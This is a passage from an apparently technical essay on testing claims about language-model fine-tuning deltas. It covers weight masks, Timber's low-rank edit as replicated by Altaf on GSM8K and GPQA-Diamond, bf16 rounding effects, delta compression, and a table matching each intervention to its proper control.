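The advantage over random selection is also uncertain. At 500 steps, the combined mask beat the random one by about 1.5 points, but almost all of this came from AIME24, a benchmark with only 30 problems, where the combined mask scored 40.3% and the random one 34.7%. They tied on MATH500, and the random mask was slightly ahead on a third benchmark. Each mask has only one run. The random mask covers 74% of the weights, and without another that covers 50%, it is unclear whether principal weights are unusually bad, non-principal weights are unusually good, or both.

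Zhu and colleagues also tested a low-rank version of retraining. They used PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts its adapter from the strongest singular directions of the pretrained weights. PiSSA did not clearly improve on ordinary LoRA, and its training often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. This fits the idea that RLVR works poorly along those directions. However, starting from large factors also changes how far a given learning rate moves their product, so a fairer comparison would match the size of the steps in W.

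They cite a report by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which rank-1 LoRA matched full-parameter reinforcement learning. If that result holds, the nearly full rank of many reinforcement learning deltas does not mean that the task needed that many directions.

### Timber's low-rank edit

Timber, Wu and colleagues' edit based on effective rank, shrinks part of a delta without retraining. If the delta's effective rank is k, Timber leaves the k strongest directions at full strength and multiplies the rest by a factor λ, with a recommended value of 0.2. Wu and colleagues reported that this improved the released instruct models.

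In Qwen3-0.6B, the cutoff leaves 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy untouched. It would leave a similar share of the energy, 99.4%, untouched in a square matrix of Gaussian noise.

Altaf compared Timber with two other edits of the same delta. One used the stable rank as the cutoff, which shrank much more of the delta than Timber did. The other scaled all directions equally, by 0.75 on average, to match the norm left by the stable-rank edit. The table gives changes from the unedited model on all 1,319 GSM8K problems, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@8 is the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

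| Edit | Energy left at full strength | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber, λ = 0.2 | 98.9% | −0.0 (−0.8 to +0.8) | +0.2 (−1.4 to +1.8) |
| Timber, λ = 0.5 | 98.9% | +0.7 (−0.0 to +1.6) | +0.8 (−0.6 to +2.3) |
| Stable-rank cutoff, λ = 0.5 | 41.4% | +0.6 (−0.5 to +1.7) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) |
| Whole delta × 0.75 | 0% | +3.4 (+2.4 to +4.5) | +2.7 (+1.1 to +4.2) |

Uniform scaling (last row) did better than the stable-rank edit on both measures, so the gain in pass@8 can be achieved without choosing which directions to change. The stable-rank edit's gain therefore does not by itself show that the weakest directions were harmful.

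On the first 300 problems, Altaf also removed the tails completely. Removing Timber's tail raised pass@1 by only 0.5 points. Removing everything below the stable-rank cutoff, which held 59% of the energy, lowered pass@1 by 4.2 points. Because this edit removed most of the delta, the drop doesn't show that the weakest directions matter individually. Removing random directions with the same total energy would provide the missing comparison.

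#### The result on GPQA-Diamond

The result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, was less certain. Wu and colleagues had reported a 5.1-point increase for this model, from 23.7% to 28.8%. Altaf measured 25.9% without an edit, and Timber at λ = 0.2 changed the score by +0.9 points (interval −2.1 to +4.0). The other values of λ gave similar results. His intervals exclude a five-point gain under his settings, but not a gain of one to three points.

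Altaf did not replicate the experiment exactly. He used a different prompt and answer format, his own method of extracting answers, four samples per question instead of three full repeats, and a limit of 2,048 new tokens instead of 8,192. When he doubled his limit, the difference was still close to zero, at −0.3 points. He did not test the model's thinking mode, where Wu and colleagues also reported gains.

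Uniform scaling lowered average accuracy on this benchmark by 3.1 points, with an interval from −7.1 to +0.9. It raised the share of questions solved at least once in four attempts by 7.5 points. The interval for that gain only just excludes zero, and Altaf notes that one such result among about thirty comparisons would be expected by chance. The right scale for a delta evidently depends on the task and the measure, so every comparison should include scaling as a control, without assuming that it generally improves performance.

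Small edits should also be checked for rounding error. Running Timber's edited model in bf16 distorted the edit by 16% of its size at λ = 0.2 and 25% at λ = 0.5. When Altaf scaled the whole delta by an amount matched to Timber's small edit, bf16 storage erased 88% of the change.

### Compressed deltas

Compression can also test what information a model needs from its delta. One-bit compression stores the sign of each entry and one scale for each matrix. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the compressed delta has a cosine of 0.80 with the original and an error of 60% of the original's norm, compared with 300% for DARE at 90%. If the model keeps its performance after compression, it does not need the exact size of each entry. But the signs for a model with 7 billion weights still take about 875 MB, so a delta that can be compressed this way without losing performance need not be simple.

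Mixed-precision methods store different parts of a delta with different numbers of bits. Altaf cites Delta-CoMe, which uses more bits for the strongest singular directions because the spectrum has a long tail. Comparing it with an even allocation of the same total number of bits would show whether the extra precision in those directions helps. If the weak directions still need some bits, a low-rank description leaves out information the model uses.

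### Conclusions each intervention allows

| Intervention | Control | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the selected entries or directions | Random parts of equal number and equal norm, and the whole delta at several scales | If the selected part does better than all of them, the choice of entries or directions matters for the task |
| Remove the selected part | Remove a random part of equal norm, and scale the whole delta to the norm that remains | If removing the selected part does more damage, the model relies on it more than on a typical part of that size |
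| Delete entries at random and rescale the rest | The base model and several random draws | If performance survives, the delta is redundant, but its location remains unknown |
| Merge several deltas | Each delta alone, at the strength it has in the merged model | If the deltas work alone but not together, they interfere |
| Retrain only the weights that changed | Random masks with the same number of weights per matrix and similar magnitudes, each with a tuned learning rate | If the random masks do as well, the selected weights are sufficient but not special |
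| Shrink the weakest singular directions | Scale the whole delta to the same norm | If scaling does as well, the cutoff adds nothing |
| Compress the delta | The same number of bits spread evenly | If the selective version does better, the parts with more bits need greater precision |
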